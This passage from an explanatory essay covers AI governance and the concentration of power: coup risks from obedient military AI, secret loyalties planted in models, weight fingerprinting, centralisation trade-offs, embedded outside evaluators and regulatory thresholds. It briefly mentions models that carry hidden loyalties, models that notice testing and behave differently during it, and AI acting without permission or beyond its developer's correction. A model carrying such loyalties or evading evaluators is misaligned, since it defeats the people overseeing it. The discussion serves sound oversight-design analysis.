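Many of the proposed remedies are forms of separation:

| Danger | Proposed separation |
|---|---|
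| Military AI obeys one leader | Several officers must approve orders to large groups of robots, or different officers command small groups |
| Someone inserts a secret loyalty | Different teams control different stages of development, several people review the code, and outsiders audit the model and its training data |
| One provider's hidden fault affects a whole army | The military uses AI from several independent developers |
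| A few people have exclusive access | Employees, auditors and representatives of several parties also get access, and using a model without safeguards needs more than one person's permission |

Another remedy protects a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Right after training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the weights and keeps copies in several safe places. If someone later alters the weights, they no longer match the fingerprint. This can reveal tampering after training but not a loyalty that someone inserted during it, so the developer still needs to divide the training work.

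Forethought would let several government bodies oversee military capabilities and would share strategic advice much more widely. The risk of a coup is very high if only one person can use AI to design weapons, but Forethought does not recommend sharing everything as widely as possible, because terrorists could then use AI to design weapons too.

### Objections to the coup argument

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup might simply remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a developer and a government, can't be removed without another party's consent. It also expects many potential coup leaders to be opportunists, who would try only if they happened to have the means. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on putting the safeguards in place early. The safeguards offer less protection against someone who has been planning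 for years.

A more optimistic objection is that AI could be a better check than people. Human soldiers helped carry out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a model that reliably refused to help would make coups harder. Forethought wants developers to train models this way but admits that the rules are difficult to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is breaking the law. The model's rules would determine which claim it accepted, so whoever wrote them would have enormous influence over the result. AI can therefore replace soldiers as a check only if no small group can write or change those rules alone.

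Rival developers may also restrain one another. If four companies have equally capable models, each can help detect the others' hidden loyalties and defend against their attacks. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project is much more dangerous, but expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise. It also warns that if AI speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could become a very large advantage.

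No country has an army of autonomous robots, so nobody can test the whole argument. But people can watch for its early steps, such as armies using AI to replace soldiers instead of assisting them, or developers restricting their best models to a few executives. If neither happens as AI improves, the argument becomes less convincing.

### Treating AI as a fourth holder of power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to extend the separation of powers to AI by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They map how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four, and propose a federal arrangement in which each actor checks the others. They claim that AI now has effects that once required an organised institution, but not that it is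 conscious or a legal person.

The map can reveal concentration that a narrower view would miss. Suppose a thousand employers all use the same model to choose whom to interview. No employer has much power over the job market, but an applicant whom the model rejects may not get an interview anywhere. A regulator who examined the employers one by one would see a thousand separate decision-makers and overlook their shared reliance on one model.

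It is less clear that the model should count as a fourth actor, separate from its developer. A model can do little to check a company that can retrain it or switch it off. Treating the model as a separate actor makes more sense if it becomes so hard to predict or correct that its developer no longer controls it. Until then, it is usually more useful to ask which people can change the model.

### Why self-governance may fail when it matters most

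*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that a developer can't truly govern itself. Sawaf compares a company that judges the safety of its own AI to a football team that officiates its own match. The team isn't refereeing at all, because a referee has to come from outside the team. Outside regulators don't solve the problem if they depend on the company for information and access.

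He places threats on a scale from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that act without anyone's permission. Developers' internal measures work best at the mild end, and he argues that relying on the developer's cooperation becomes less safe as threats grow more severe. He points out that no AI provider paused after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models.

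That example is weak evidence, since a company may refuse to pause because it disagrees about the danger. Limited liability is a better reason to think he is right. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so if its model does $1 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of the loss. The gap between the company's interest and everyone else's therefore widens as the harm grows, although its managers may also care about their reputations, their freedom and other people's lives.

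The argument from the meaning of "governance" proves less. A company's internal safety team may not be a referee, but it can still prevent accidents. Sawaf also judges every framework as pass or fail, so one that works against all but the worst threats would count as a failure. A designer would usually want to keep such a framework and add protection for the worst cases.

His alternative is a judgement layer outside the developer's control but connected to the AI while it runs. This would give outside authorities the access they now lack, letting them see what the system does and inspect the layer's decisions. But if one organisation ran the layer for every developer, it could block any of their models, creating a new concentration of control.

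### The case for central control

Dividing AI development among several companies gives spies more copies of dangerous models to steal, and each company may cut back on testing to keep up with its rivals. One central project could pool money for safety and security. It could also stop training as soon as its staff found a serious danger, whereas separate companies would first have to agree to stop.

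Suppose each of four developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. Together they would average 40 thefts in 100 years. A single well-guarded project with a 5 per cent chance each year would average five, so centralisation would prevent 35. But suppose it also created a 2 per cent chance each year that the project's leaders would seize power, a risk that rivals would otherwise have removed. Centralisation would be better only if a coup did less than about 17.5 times as much harm as a theft. These figures are invented, and a small change to the 2 per cent could reverse the answer.

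The case for centralisation would be stronger if records of attempted thefts showed that well-funded attackers regularly stole weights from companies but failed against government projects, or if there were evidence that companies shortened their safety tests whenever a rival released a model. Evidence that auditors could detect planted loyalties only with tools as good as the developer's would favour keeping several developers, because nobody outside a single project would have tools that good. It would also count against centralisation if senior officials in other secret programmes often got round the access rules.

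There are intermediate options. The internet's root key has one custodian, but outsiders must help to activate it. Similarly, one secure facility could store several companies' weights while different bodies approved training, release and military use. Forethought would avoid centralisation unless it was needed to reduce other risks. If a government centralised development anyway, Forethought would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and would let several organisations sell access to the resulting models.

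### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it.

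Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may notice that someone is testing it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it.

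Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, began working at Anthropic in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Sharing evaluators creates this risk but reduces the number of experts needed.

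OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, but Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

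### Who chooses, who pays and who can stop

The companies choose their own evaluators, much as a property developer might choose a private building inspector. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an evaluator. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One auditor might examine everything, while another might check only a few controls that it had helped to design. This gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

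Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's criteria for independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), rule out evaluators who hold its shares. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the company also uses Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on one evaluation fee, but the joint business could be worth much more to it than the fee. If an independent body collected money from all developers and assigned the evaluators, developers would have less control over who evaluates them and how those evaluators are paid.

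Publication terms have improved in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions and can require only narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, still needs permission to publish.

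Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions about OpenAI but has less freedom to use what employees say. Suppose an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would learn that evidence was missing but not necessarily what it was.

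The evaluators can embarrass a company that makes a dangerous decision, but the company still decides whether to stop. The accord's board committee could have more power if its members were willing to use it, but they may be easy to replace. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him but needed the staff's cooperation to make the dismissal last. If AI replaced most of those employees, a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, or a chief executive might find it easier to ignore everyone else, depending on who controlled the company's AI.

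By early December the accord had deadlines but still no legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Earlier promises are a reason for caution. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises an assessment of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies scored an average of 17 per cent for protecting model weights and 34 per cent for third-party reporting. The assessment used public evidence, so it may underrate companies that kept their security measures secret.

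### What the thresholds measure

Laws on advanced AI set thresholds above which developers face more scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation and, unlike the voluntary evaluators, can order the developer to withdraw the model if necessary.

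California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

The research institute RAND uses a different scale for protecting model weights. Its five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs to the most determined operations of leading states. For higher levels, RAND describes controls such as requiring more than one person to authorise access. Some developers have adopted this control, including Anthropic, which introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights in 2025. The rule can stop one dishonest engineer, but it provides little protection against a chief executive who can dismiss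 both people.

| Measure | What it tracks best | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Likely capability, and so possible harm | A more efficient method can produce the same capability with less computing power |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance, and roughly how many people use the products | A small company can train a dangerous model before selling anything |
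| Measured capability | Possible harm | The developer may run the tests, and the model may behave differently during them |
| Strength of the attacker | The protection needed against theft | Senior staff may already have access |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check early, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. A threshold based on measured capability avoids that problem but gives the developer a reason to find that its model falls just below the line, like an engineer who wants a lower safety grade.

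There are therefore several rough measures of consequence but none of reversibility, which varies greatly between releases. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Despite this difference, two models trained with the same amount of computing power can face the same thresholds. Security levels help prevent one irreversible event, the theft of weights, but they don't measure how hard a planned release would be to undo.

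These measures reflect concentration of control even less well. Two developers could have equal revenue and equally capable models, but one has five close rivals and needs several teams to approve any change to its model. The other is a year ahead of everyone else, and its founder can change the model alone. None of the four measures would require stronger separation at the second company than at the first.

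A regulator could measure concentration of control by how far a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, how many people must agree before anyone changes a model's rules, and how many essential public services depend on that model. The developer's lead would be hardest to measure, because companies keep some of their best models private. The number of people who must agree is easier to test. An inspector could ask a senior executive to try to change a test copy of the model without the required approvals, and see whether anyone stopped the change.
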